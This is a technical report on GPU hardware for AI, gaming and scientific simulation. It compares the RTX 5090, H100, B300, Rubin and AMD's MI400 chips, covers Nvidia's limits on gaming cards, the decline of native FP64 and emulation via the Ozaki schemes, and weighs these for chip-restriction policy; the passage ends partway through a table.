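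**Frame generation** adds whole frames between the rendered ones. After the game has rendered two frames, one network estimates how everything moved from the first to the second, and another draws the frames in between. Nvidia's first version, in 2022, added one frame between each pair and used a dedicated circuit to estimate motion. In 2025 Nvidia switched to a neural network for that step and raised the limit to three extra frames. The limit is now five, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 50 Series*. The picture looks smoother, but the game doesn't respond to the player any faster, because the extra frames don't reflect any new input.

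With five generated frames and fourfold upscaling, the game renders only one in 24 of the pixels on the screen.

**Neural shading** puts small neural networks inside shaders, the programs that compute the colour of each pixel. To compress textures, for example, a developer trains a small network to reproduce a material's textures. The game stores the network and a compact set of numbers instead of the full images. At each pixel, the shader runs a few of these numbers through the network to recover the colour and other properties. Nvidia reports that this can cut memory use to a seventh of what ordinary compressed textures need. In a separate demonstration, neural versions of the materials on a lantern and some fabric took up 333 MB instead of 1,110 MB.

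One of these techniques, Nvidia's Neural Radiance Cache, trains a tiny network during play. Light in a room bounces many times, and following every bounce is slow, so the game follows most rays for only one bounce and uses the network to estimate the light from the remaining bounces. The game keeps training the network on fresh samples from the scene, so the network adapts when a door opens or a lamp goes out. Gaming therefore includes some AI training, although on a very small scale.

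The newest technique, DLSS 5, gives a neural network a larger role in how the picture looks. The network takes the game's colours, geometry and motion vectors and produces more realistic lighting, skin and materials, according to MySmartPrice's *NVIDIA Announces DLSS 5 With 3D-Guided Neural Rendering*. IBTimes UK's *DLSS 5 Supported Cards Hint RTX 50 GPUs May Lead NVIDIA's Next* reports that a demonstration in March 2026 needed two RTX 5090s, one to render the game and one to run the network. By September, DLSS 5 ran on a single card, and Nvidia released it with the game *NBA 2K27* for the RTX 50 series. Some developers may be reluctant to use it. Jon Peddie Research's *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering* says a generative network may change a face or a material in ways the artists did not intend, so studios will have to test its output carefully.

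### The RTX 5090, H100 and B300

All matrix rates in the table are dense rates in TFLOPS. The FP16 and FP8 rates assume that the chip stores running totals in FP32, which AI developers usually prefer for training.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 105 | 67 | About 80 |
| FP16, matrix | 210 | 989 | About 2,500 |
| FP8, matrix | 419 | About 2,000 | 5,000 |
| FP4, matrix | 1,676 | Not supported | 15,000 |
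| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link, both directions | 0.128 TB/s (PCIe) | 0.9 TB/s (NVLink) | 1.8 TB/s (NVLink) |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | Roughly $30,000 | Probably over $50,000 |

The specifications come from Nvidia and the gaming card's price from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, though shops have often charged much more for the card. Nvidia does not publish list prices for its data-centre GPUs, so the prices given for them are rough. The H100 figure is based on typical prices around 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 costs almost five times as much as top server and workstation CPUs, one of which, from AMD, cost $11,699.

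The gaming card is the fastest of the three in ordinary (vector) FP32 arithmetic, which games use heavily, but it is weak in matrix arithmetic. Its rate for multiplying FP16 matrices and summing the products in FP32 is only twice its FP32 vector rate. That ratio was the same on the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, but it has risen to about 30 on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

Gaming cards have kept up with AI chips better in low-precision formats. The RTX 3090 did not support FP8 or FP4, while the RTX 5090's FP4 rate is 16 times its FP32 vector rate.

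*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie (2025), describes Nvidia's best gaming GPUs as not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre GPUs. That description is hard to defend if the comparison is with the B300, which is 9 to 12 times as fast in matrix arithmetic. The gap with the H100 is smaller, at a factor of nearly five, and the gaming card can partly close it by using FP4.

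### Physical differences and vendor limits

Part of the RTX 5090's disadvantage comes from Nvidia's product decisions rather than the limits of its chip. The clearest example is that its matrix units multiply FP16 numbers at 419 TFLOPS when they keep running totals in FP16, but at only 210 TFLOPS when they keep them in FP32. The A100 and H100 don't slow down with FP32 totals.

The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX 5090. Nvidia gives its FP16 rate as 504 TFLOPS, whether totals are kept in FP16 or FP32. Adjusted for its higher clock speed and larger number of active multiprocessors, the card is exactly as fast as the RTX 5090 with FP16 totals and twice as fast with FP32 totals. The chip design therefore includes the circuits for full speed, and Nvidia must be limiting them on the gaming card. It did the same in the two previous generations.

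The limit affects FP16, BF16, TF32 and FP8, the main formats for training, but not FP4 or 8-bit integers, which are mainly useful for running finished models. It probably affects games very little, since their neural networks are small and can often keep totals in FP16. Nvidia has thus found a way to make a card less attractive for AI training with little effect on players, though the limit is only a factor of two.

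Most of the remaining gap in FP16 is physical. The H100 is 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090, and removing the limit would reduce this to 2.4 times. Each H100 multiprocessor does 2,048 FP16 multiply-and-adds per cycle, four times as many as an RTX 5090 multiprocessor can do at full speed. The RTX 5090 partly makes up for this with more multiprocessors and a higher clock speed.

Memory capacity is partly a product decision too. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB, three times as much as the RTX 5090, though its memory connection has the same width and speed. It cost about $8,500 at launch, four times as much as the gaming card. Owners can increase a card's memory by soldering, and workshops in China have doubled the memory of RTX 4090s to 48 GB. Nobody can add HBM this way, because the chip has no connections for it.

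The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink hardware, and Nvidia's GeForce drivers also restrict the slower PCIe connection that remains. The drivers stop gaming cards from reading each other's memory directly, so data has to pass through the computer's main memory. In 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that restored direct access on the RTX 4090.

The weakest barrier is Nvidia's licence for GeForce drivers, which since the end of 2017 has prohibited their use in data centres, except for blockchain work. Large companies have good reason to comply, because Nvidia could sue them or stop supplying them, but a smuggler or a hostile government has much less to lose. Aarne and Petrie say that legal and practical reasons together keep major companies from using gaming cards, even though the cards are arguably better value.

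### Running and training AI models on gaming cards

Gaming cards run image generators well. In Nvidia's tests, an RTX 4090 took 15 seconds to make a picture with the FLUX.dev model in FP16, and an RTX 5090 took just over five seconds in FP4. Part of the speedup came from FP4's shorter numbers. For most owners, the lower memory use matters more. The model needs more than 23 GB in FP16 but less than 10 GB in FP4, so it fits on much cheaper cards.

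The 32-billion-weight language model from the section on memory, stored in NVFP4, leaves 14 GB free on an RTX 5090 for users' KV caches. A 10,000-token conversation needs a 1.3 GB cache. The table shows how many users each chip could serve at once with conversations of that length, and the highest total speed its memory bandwidth would allow. The prices are the rough ones above, with $55,000 for the B300.

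| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 10 | 47 | 205 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 580 | 2,000 | 5,700 |
| Tokens per second for each $1,000 of chip | 290 | 66 | 100 |
| Tokens per joule | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The gaming card delivers about three to four times as much performance per dollar as the others, but only about a quarter to a third as much per watt. Electricity is cheap enough that the purchase price matters more than power use. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an RTX 5090 at full power for three years would cost about $1,200. Servers, space and cooling would add to that, and a company would need about ten gaming cards to match one B300.

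The advantage also shrinks with larger models. A trillion-weight model needs 18 RTX 5090s, which would have to exchange data over PCIe for every token.

Training needs even more memory, usually about 16 bytes per weight. That covers the weight itself, the proposed change, the FP32 master copy and two running averages that steer the changes. An RTX 5090 could hold at most 2 billion weights this way, an H100 5 billion and a B300 18 billion, with no room left for intermediate results. Developers can adapt larger models on a gaming card by freezing the original weights in a 4-bit format and training a small set of extra ones.

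A gaming card can train a small model from scratch. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Running at half their peak BF16 rates, an RTX 5090 would need 13 days and an H100 just under three. The gaming card could finish in about a week if Nvidia did not limit its speed when accumulating results in FP32.

### Games without matrix units

No game used matrix units in 2017, so a government could have banned them in gaming cards without affecting any games. Some games now use them, so a ban would have an effect, but matrix units are still not essential.

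Most games still have to run without matrix units. Most Windows games use the GPU through Microsoft's DirectX software, whose top feature set, DirectX 12 Ultimate, has required ray tracing since 2020 but does not require matrix units. The original PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series consoles have no matrix units, and few big studios can give up sales on those consoles.

Newer consoles have begun to include hardware for neural networks. The PlayStation 5 Pro of 2024 has extra hardware for them and uses it for upscaling. The Nintendo Switch 2 of 2025 has an Nvidia chip with tensor cores and supports DLSS. Sony and AMD have also shown designs for future hardware in which groups of a GPU's processing units work together on neural networks.

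PC software is moving in the same direction. Until 2025, DLSS used the tensor cores through CUDA, and a game's own shaders could not use them. Nvidia and Microsoft then developed Cooperative Vectors, an interface that lets any shader use matrix units through DirectX. Nvidia expects neural shaders to become the main kind in games, although it sells the hardware and would benefit if they did.

Without matrix units, players would lose some of the speed they gain from upscaling. On the RTX 5090, the FP8 matrix rate with FP16 accumulation is eight times the FP16 vector rate. Suppose a game takes 24 milliseconds to render a full 4K frame and 6 to render a quarter of the pixels. If the upscaling network takes 1 millisecond on the matrix units, it would take at least 8 on the vector units.

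| | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full 4K, no upscaling | 24 ms | 42 |
| Upscaling on the vector unit | 14 ms | 71 |
| Upscaling on matrix units | 7 ms | 143 |

Removing the matrix units would halve the frame rate in this example, but upscaling would still be worthwhile. Developers could also use simpler methods, as AMD did for years with versions of its FSR upscaler that needed no matrix units. Those versions ran faster but generally produced worse pictures than DLSS. A network as large as the one in DLSS 5 would probably be much too slow on the vector unit.

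Some studios already plan around these techniques. For *Monster Hunter Wilds*, released in 2025, Capcom's recommended PC hardware reached 60 frames a second at 1,920 by 1,080 only with frame generation. The game offers a version of frame generation that works without matrix units, but the history of ray tracing suggests that such alternatives may not last. Ray tracing was optional when Nvidia added ray-tracing cores to gaming cards in 2018, but by the end of 2024 *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* required those cores on a PC.

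A ban on matrix units would therefore make many current games run slower or look worse, and in a few years it might make some unplayable. Limiting the units' speed would do much less harm. DLSS 5 officially supports every card in the RTX 50 series, including the RTX 5070, which reaches 494 TFLOPS in dense FP4, a thirtieth of the B300's rate.

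## The decline of native double precision

Of the three uses, only simulation needs fast double precision (FP64). From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, Nvidia made its main data-centre GPU faster in FP64 with each generation. It then removed almost all the FP64 circuits from the B300 and restored only some of them in Rubin.

### FP64 rates since 2017

The table gives peak rates in TFLOPS. The FP64 rates are native, meaning that dedicated circuits do the arithmetic. The last column gives the dense matrix rate for the shortest floating-point format each chip supports.

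| Chip | FP64, vector | FP64, matrix | Shortest format, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 7.8 | None | FP16: 125 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 19.5 | FP16: 312 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 | FP8: about 2,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | About 40 | About 40 | FP4: about 10,000 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | About 1.2 | About 1.2 | FP4: 15,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 33 | None listed | FP4: 35,000 |
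| AMD MI300X (2023) | 82 | 163 | FP8: about 2,600 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 79 | 79 | FP4: about 10,000 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 5 | 5 | FP4: 40,000 |
| AMD MI430X (due 2027) | 288* | 288* | FP4: 9,200 |

*AMD gives one FP64 figure for the MI430X and does not say whether it is a vector or matrix rate. It also does not say whether the FP4 rate is dense.

Most of these figures come from the manufacturers. Matsuoka gives the FP64 rates for the B200 and B300, Wccftech lists Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, and HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* gives the dense rates for the MI355X. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* lists the MI355X's sparse FP4 rate, which is twice the dense rate.

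The peak FP64 speed of Nvidia's AI chips fell in two steps, then partly recovered. The H100 reaches 67 TFLOPS because its matrix units are twice as fast in FP64 as its vector units. The B200's matrix units are no faster in FP64 than its vector units, so its peak is only about 40 TFLOPS. The B300's peak is 97% lower than the B200's. Rubin's vector units reach 33 TFLOPS. Nvidia also advertises 200 TFLOPS for FP64 matrix products on Rubin, but that figure is for emulated FP64, which software builds from low-precision arithmetic.

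AMD cut back too, halving its FP64 matrix rate between the MI300X and the MI355X, but it started from a much higher level. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best data-centre GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's.

The number of FP64 lanes in each streaming multiprocessor explains most of Nvidia's figures. The A100 has 32 in each of its 108 multiprocessors. At 1.41 GHz, with each lane doing one multiply-and-add (two operations) per cycle, the chip reaches 108 × 32 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 9.7 TFLOPS. The H100 has 64 lanes per multiprocessor. The B300's rate is consistent with only two, as on Nvidia's gaming cards, and Rubin's is consistent with 32.

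By cutting FP64 hardware, Nvidia gained room for AI arithmetic. The B300 has the same 208 billion transistors as the B200 but 1.5 times its dense FP4 rate. As a rule, a multiplier's area grows with the square of the significand's length. By that estimate, the multipliers in the B200's roughly 9,500 FP64 lanes would take up as much space as 6.6 million FP4 multipliers, more than the roughly 4 million the B300 needs to reach its FP4 rate. The real saving was smaller because the rule covers only the multipliers, but it was probably still large.

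### Double precision on gaming cards

Nvidia had used FP64 to separate its products long before the B300. In 2010, its Fermi data-centre cards ran FP64 at half their FP32 speed. The GeForce GTX 480 gaming card used the same chip, but Nvidia limited its FP64 speed to an eighth of its FP32 speed. Later gaming chips were built with few FP64 circuits, and their FP64 rate fell to 1/32 of the FP32 rate in 2014 and to 1/64 in 2020. Those circuits allow programs with FP64 instructions to run correctly, but slowly.

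The decline of native double precision (FP64) did not affect gamers, but scientists who had hoped to run simulations on cheap gaming cards had to buy data-centre cards at several times the price. A limit on FP64 therefore separates simulation from games very well, but it restricts simulation, which governments want to leave unrestricted.

Nvidia has sold a data-centre GPU with hardly any FP64 before. In its Maxwell generation of 2014 and 2015, it applied the 1/32 ratio to every chip. The M40 data-centre card reached about 0.2 TFLOPS in FP64, compared with 1.4 for the K40 of 2013. Nvidia kept selling older cards to scientists until 2016, when the P100 raised the rate to about 5 TFLOPS. The B300's low FP64 rate may also prove temporary, although Rubin has restored less of the lost performance than the P100 did.

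### The trend since the mid-2000s

Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300 in a longer-term context with data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. They took peak rates from Nvidia's documents where they could, and from hardware databases otherwise. For each format, they used the vector rate until matrix units supported that format, and the matrix rate after that. They then fitted an exponential curve, in which performance after t years is proportional to e^(βt) and doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years, or about 0.69 ÷ β.

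FP64 has two fitted curves, one for GPUs with more than eight FP64 lanes per multiprocessor and one for the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Format | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years | 127-fold |
| FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years | 63-fold |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 lanes | 40% | 2.05 years | 29-fold |
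| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 lanes | 20% | 3.79 years | 6-fold |

The FP32 figure is too high for real FP32 arithmetic because it counts TF32. The FP64 doubling times suggest slow improvement, even though FP64 performance has recently declined on Nvidia's best chips. The B300 has only two FP64 lanes per multiprocessor, so it belongs to the group with few lanes, and its very low rate does not pull down the other group's growth. A single growth curve also cannot show that FP64 performance peaked in 2022.

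### A stencil on the B300

Matsuoka's stencil example shows how the decline limits a simulation's speed. The B300 has 1.3 TFLOPS of FP64 (Matsuoka uses the higher of two published figures) and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so at full bandwidth it can do only 1.3 ÷ 8 = 0.16 operations per byte. The stencil needs about 0.5. It therefore runs at 1.3 TFLOPS instead of the 4 that memory would allow, and two-thirds of the bandwidth goes unused.

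The same calculation for other chips, using vector rates, gives the results below. It assumes that the MI430X's 288 TFLOPS is a vector rate.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic limit reached at | Stencil speed | Share of FP64 peak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 10 operations per byte | 1.7 TFLOPS | 5% |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 5 | 4 TFLOPS | 10% |
| B300 | 8 TB/s | 0.16 | 1.3 TFLOPS | 100% |
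| Rubin | 22 TB/s | 1.5 | 11 TFLOPS | 33% |
| MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | 0.21 | 5 TFLOPS | 100% |
| MI430X | 23.3 TB/s | 12 | 11.7 TFLOPS | 4% |

This stencil would run about a quarter slower on a B300 than on an H100, even though the B300 has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Programs that do more arithmetic per byte would slow down far more. For large matrix products in native FP64, the B300 is about 50 times slower than the H100.

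AMD's MI455X is nearly as unbalanced as the B300. Its FP64 rate is four times as high, but it also has almost three times the bandwidth.

### Complaints from users

One of the most specific complaints comes from planning for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA hopes to launch in the early 2040s to photograph planets around other stars. These planets can be ten billion times dimmer than their stars, so the telescope will block the starlight and use mirrors that change shape to cancel what leaks past. Heat and mechanical drift constantly disturb the optics, so a computer will have to recalculate the shape of the mirrors, ideally tens or hundreds of times a second.

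*Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (Lyu, Manjarekar and Bleier, 2026) proposes putting that computer on a second spacecraft flying near the telescope, and compares the chips it could use. Most of the work is multiplying a column of measurements by large stored matrices, which occupy about 110 GB in FP64. The paper's model gives about 35 corrections per second on one B200 and 104 on three.

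They found that the B300 would be much slower than the B200, despite its larger memory. A rough calculation shows why. The program uses each 8-byte matrix entry for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 0.25. Reading 110 GB takes about 14 milliseconds on either chip. The arithmetic takes less than 1 millisecond on the B200 and about 23 on the B300. (Lyu and colleagues put the B200's FP64 peak at 37 TFLOPS in one place and 74 in another. The lower figure matches Nvidia's rate for its eight-GPU servers, and the higher one may be a total for two GPUs.)

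They warn that commercial chips will probably become less suited to this kind of work. But they say they chose FP64 as a cautious assumption, because researchers do not yet know how lower precision would affect the images. If FP32 were good enough, the matrices would shrink to 55 GB, and a B300 could read them in 7 milliseconds with plenty of FP32 arithmetic capacity to spare.

Much of the other public criticism comes from AMD, which competes with Nvidia for supercomputer contracts. At the HPC User Forum, a meeting of supercomputer users and suppliers in Austin in May 2026, AMD (2026) argued that low precision could also harm AI, because many future models will learn from simulated data and will inherit the errors of inaccurate simulations. At the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, an AMD executive predicted that high-precision work would "exist for a very long time" (Roach, 2026,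 *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*). At the same conference, AMD also attacked Nvidia's use of emulation (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X*).

AMD has an obvious interest in making these arguments, but Nvidia's own specifications show that the B300's FP64 rate is low enough to slow down ordinary simulations.

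### How much double precision simulations need

The argument against the critics is that many simulations could never use all the FP64 throughput they had. The stencil in the example uses 5% of the H100's peak FP64 vector throughput and 10% of the B200's, so Nvidia could have removed 90% of the B200's FP64 lanes without slowing that stencil.

The long-run data support this view. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that on GPUs with many FP64 lanes, FP64 performance grew about 11% a year faster than memory bandwidth, so chip makers were adding arithmetic capacity that stencil and sparse-matrix programs could not use. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that memory limited the telescope programs on every modern high-performance chip they surveyed except the B300. Some simulations can also run at least partly in FP32.

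This argument justifies a smaller FP64 unit, but not one as small as the B300's. The stencil could use 4 TFLOPS, but the B300 provides only 1.3. Rubin looks much more reasonable, because its FP64 peak is three times what the stencil can use. Some margin is necessary, since peak rates assume that every instruction is a multiply-and-add. A program that mostly adds reaches half the peak, and divisions and square roots take many instructions each.

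Rubin has less spare arithmetic capacity for other programs. Williams and colleagues measured intensities of 1.09 to 1.64 for three-dimensional Fourier transforms, and Rubin reaches its arithmetic limit at 1.5. Dense matrix work needs much more arithmetic for each byte of data. It is a small part of most scientific computing but dominates some programs, such as certain quantum chemistry calculations. For these, the drop from the H100's 67 TFLOPS to Rubin's 33 is a loss unless emulation can replace the missing circuits.

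Large research centres seem willing to accept Rubin. According to Nvidia (2026), buyers include the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, for its Doudna supercomputer, and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nvidia offers them racks with up to 144 Rubin GPUs and 5,000 TFLOPS of native FP64, about 35 per GPU. These purchases are only moderate evidence that 33 TFLOPS per GPU is enough, because the centres also want the GPUs for AI and already have a lot of software written for Nvidia's chips.

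### AMD's separate chip for simulation

AMD has responded by splitting its product line in two. heise online's *Back to basics* describes the MI355X as a hybrid for both AI and FP64 work. In the MI400 series, which follows it, AMD intends the MI455X for large AI data centres and the MI430X for scientific computing and "sovereign AI" (AI systems that a country runs for itself).

The MI430X and MI455X have the same memory, with 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth, but the MI430X has 58 times the FP64 rate and a bit less than a quarter of the FP4 rate. AMD builds its data-centre GPUs from several small dies, so it can probably change the dies that do the arithmetic and keep much of the rest. This would make a separate scientific chip cheaper to develop for AMD than for Nvidia, which puts nearly everything on two very large dies.

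The MI430X's specifications are still projections. In May 2026, AMD expected more than 200 TFLOPS of vector FP64, and it later raised the figure to 288. *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD aims to ship the first chips in early 2027.

*AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports AMD's estimates that the MI430X is 4 to 5.6 times as fast on four scientific benchmarks as the MI300A, which AMD launched in 2023. AMD compared modelled results for the MI430X with measured results for the MI300A. It expects the MI430X to reach about 66% of its FP64 peak on Linpack, the dense matrix benchmark used to rank supercomputers. That is about 190 TFLOPS per GPU, so about 5,300 GPUs could reach exascale, a billion billion operations per second. Reaching exascale with native FP64 would take at least 30,000 Rubin GPUs or more than 750,000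 B300s.

The MI430X has a much smaller advantage in simulations limited by memory bandwidth. It would be only about 6% faster than Rubin on the stencil, because their bandwidths are nearly equal. Most stencil and sparse-matrix programs can use only a small part of its FP64 rate, so laboratories with a lot of dense matrix work will benefit most. Buyers so far include Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, for its Discovery supercomputer, and Alice Recoque, a European project in France.

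### AI on the MI430X

The MI430X is a scientific chip that is also good at AI. Its FP4 rate of 9,200 TFLOPS is about 60% of the B300's and more than five times that of the RTX 5090 gaming card. AMD advertises the chip for training, adapting and running AI models.

The MI430X should be particularly good at generating text. With the 32-billion-weight model from the section on memory, its bandwidth would let it generate up to 1,290 tokens per second for one user, slightly more than Rubin's 1,222. A trillion-weight model would fit on two MI430Xs.

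Training large models would be harder, because the MI430X has only about a quarter of Rubin's FP4 throughput and slower links. AMD connects the chips directly in groups of four, and Peddie gives a link speed of 384 GB/s per GPU in each direction, or about 0.77 TB/s in total. Rubin has 3.6 TB/s per GPU, in groups of up to 72. A developer could still train on thousands of MI430Xs over an ordinary data-centre network, but would probably need several times as many chips as with Rubin.

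### Rubin HPC

Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a simulation chip it plans to ship in 2028, at SC26 in Chicago on 16 November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). Nvidia expects AI agents to create much of the demand. Agents can propose far more materials, molecules and designs than people can, and scientists will want to simulate these candidates before building any.

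Nvidia has not disclosed the chip's FP64 rate, memory, power or price, according to *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026). A rough estimate for its 50,000 vector lanes, at Rubin's clock speed, is 227 TFLOPS in FP32. The FP64 rate would depend on the ratio of FP64 to FP32 throughput that Nvidia chooses.

| FP64 rate as a share of the FP32 rate | Where Nvidia has used it | FP64 on Rubin HPC |
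|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | V100, A100, H100 | About 113 TFLOPS |
| 1/4 | Rubin | About 57 TFLOPS |
| 1/64 | B300 and recent gaming cards | About 3.5 TFLOPS |

The lowest option is unlikely for a chip meant for simulation. Even the highest would give Rubin HPC less than half the MI430X's rate, unless Rubin HPC's matrix units also handled FP64. The lower rate might matter little for most simulations if Nvidia gives the chip much more bandwidth. Nvidia has also not said how fast the chip will be in FP8 or FP4, so its usefulness for AI is unknown.

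### FP64 as a test of what a chip is for

Simulation seems to be getting its own products, from AMD in 2027 and probably from Nvidia in 2028. But a rule that restricted AI chips and exempted any GPU with strong native FP64 would exempt many of the GPUs that developers have used for AI.

An exemption for chips above 30 TFLOPS would cover Rubin, the B200 and the H100. Raising the threshold to 60 would remove the exemption for Rubin and the B200 but keep it for the H100, which was the standard chip for training large models for about two years. AMD's MI300X and MI355X would also be exempt. A threshold of 200 would exempt only the MI430X, but a buyer who couldn't get B300s could use MI430Xs for AI instead.

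Weak FP64 is better evidence that a chip is designed for AI when the chip also has very fast short-format arithmetic. The B300, the MI455X and Google's TPUs fit this description. Laboratories that need FP64 have little reason to choose these chips over a Rubin or an MI430X, so restricting the chips would do limited harm to simulation. The harm would be greater if software could make their AI arithmetic accurate enough for scientific work.

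## Rebuilding double precision from AI arithmetic

Software can already get double-precision (FP64) results from AI arithmetic in some scientific work. A program can compute a rough answer quickly and then correct it, a method programmers have used for decades but which works only for certain problems. It can also build each FP64 multiplication from many multiplications of shorter numbers, which is usually called emulation. Emulation suits more programs, and Nvidia now offers it as a substitute for much of the FP64 hardware it has removed.

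### Iterative refinement

In iterative refinement, a program solves equations in a short format and repeatedly corrects the answer using errors measured in FP64. Suppose a computer has to solve 7x = 22 but can only divide to two significant digits. Its first answer is 3.1. An accurate check gives 7 × 3.1 = 21.7, which is 0.3 too low. Dividing 0.3 by 7 gives a correction of 0.043, so the answer becomes 3.143. This is slightly too high, so the next correction is −0.00014, which gives 3.14286. The true answer is 3.142857…, so each round adds about two correct digits.

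In a large problem, nearly all the work can be done in the short format. Solving n equations with a dense matrix takes about ⅔n³ operations, while checking the answer takes about 2n². For 10,000 equations, each check adds 0.03% to the work.

Whether the answer converges depends on the condition number, which measures how much a small change in the equations can change the solution. Each round multiplies the remaining error by roughly the condition number times the rounding error of the short format. FP16's rounding error is about 0.0005, so with a condition number of 100, the error shrinks about 20-fold each round. If the condition number is above about 2,000, the corrections are too inaccurate to reduce the error, and the method fails.

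The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have a condition number of about 40,000. Their solution is x = y = 1, but FP16 rounds both equations to x + y = 2, which has infinitely many solutions, so the program has no useful starting point.

Iterative refinement has another drawback, which Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*. Programmers have to analyse it separately for each kind of problem, and usually have to change their code. With emulation, a program can keep calling the same matrix library.

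### Ozaki I: cutting numbers into slices

The leading emulation method is the Ozaki scheme for matrix multiplication, named after the Japanese researcher Katsuhisa Ozaki. Like the program that rebuilt FP32 from FP16 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it splits long numbers into short pieces, but it chooses the pieces so that the matrix unit makes no rounding errors.

The first version works like long multiplication. A machine that can only multiply single digits can still work out 47 × 83. It computes 4 × 8 = 32 hundreds, 4 × 3 + 7 × 8 = 68 tens and 7 × 3 = 21 units, which add up to 3,901.

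For two matrices, the program goes through four steps:

1. It scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, so that every entry becomes a long whole number.
2. It cuts these numbers into slices that fit the matrix unit, for example 7 bits each for 8-bit integers (INT8).
3. It multiplies slices of one matrix by slices of the other on the matrix units.
4. It shifts the results into place and adds them up in FP64.

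The third step is exact because the product of two 7-bit slices has at most 14 bits, and a 32-bit running total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products.

The drawback is the number of matrix products. An FP64 significand has 53 bits, which takes eight slices of 7 bits. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 products. The program can leave out pairs too small to matter, but 36 remain. Seven slices are sometimes enough and take 28 products, while ten take 55. The number of products grows roughly with the square of the number of slices.

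### Ozaki II: working with remainders

Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, replaced the slices with remainders. The program picks several divisors, called moduli, that have no common factors. It then multiplies only the remainders that the original numbers leave when divided by each modulus. For 47 × 83, the moduli 13, 16 and 19 are enough:

| Modulus | Remainder of 47 | Remainder of 83 | Product of the remainders | Remainder of that product |
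|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 16 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 13 |
| 19 | 9 | 7 | 63 | 6 |

The true product must leave remainders of 1, 13 and 6 on division by 13, 16 and 19. According to the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one whole number from 0 to 3,951 (one less than 13 × 16 × 19) does so. One way to find it by hand is to start at 1 and keep adding 13 until the remainder on division by 16 is 13, which happens at 157. The next step is to keep adding 208 (13 × 16), which leaves the first two remainders unchanged, until the remainder on division by 19 is 6, which happens at 3,901.

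The same method works for whole matrices, because remainders can be added as well as multiplied. The program does one matrix product for each modulus and then reconstructs every entry of the result.

The moduli multiplied together must exceed the range of possible results. For FP64 matrices of 16,384 × 16,384, that takes about 121 bits: 53 for each input, 14 for adding up the products and one for the sign. The 16 largest moduli suitable for INT8 run from 256 down to 191 and provide about 125 bits. Ozaki II therefore needs about 16 matrix multiplications where Ozaki I needs 28 or 36. Each additional modulus adds one multiplication and about 4 bits of precision to each input, so the number of multiplications grows linearly with precision.

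The number of products depends on the data. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) reports 15 to 19, including one to estimate the largest result, for matrices whose entries vary in size by different amounts. For comparable accuracy, Ozaki I needs 8 to 11 slices, which require 36 to 66 products.

Nvidia has since cut back INT8 hardware in favour of FP8 and FP4, so researchers adapted Ozaki II to FP8. The FP8 version needs more computation for each modulus because the usual FP8 format skips some whole numbers above 16. Each remainder therefore has to be split across two or three FP8 numbers, and each modulus takes three products. Matsuoka counts 37 FP8 products for one FP64 product, with three for each of 12 moduli and one to estimate the largest result.

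Rubin also has a new integer format, TI16, that covers values from −2,047 to 2,047. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software uses TI16 to speed up both versions of the Ozaki scheme.

### When emulation is faster

Emulation can only beat native FP64 if the chip's short-format rate, divided by the number of products, is higher than its FP64 rate. The table gives this upper limit in TFLOPS, using dense matrix rates for the short formats. (For INT8, the unit is trillions of integer operations per second.)

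| Chip | Short-format rate | Products needed | Emulated FP64, upper limit | Native FP64 | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | INT8: 661 | 16 | 41 | 1.3 | 32 times |
| H100 | INT8: 1,979 | 16 | 124 | 67 | 1.8 times |
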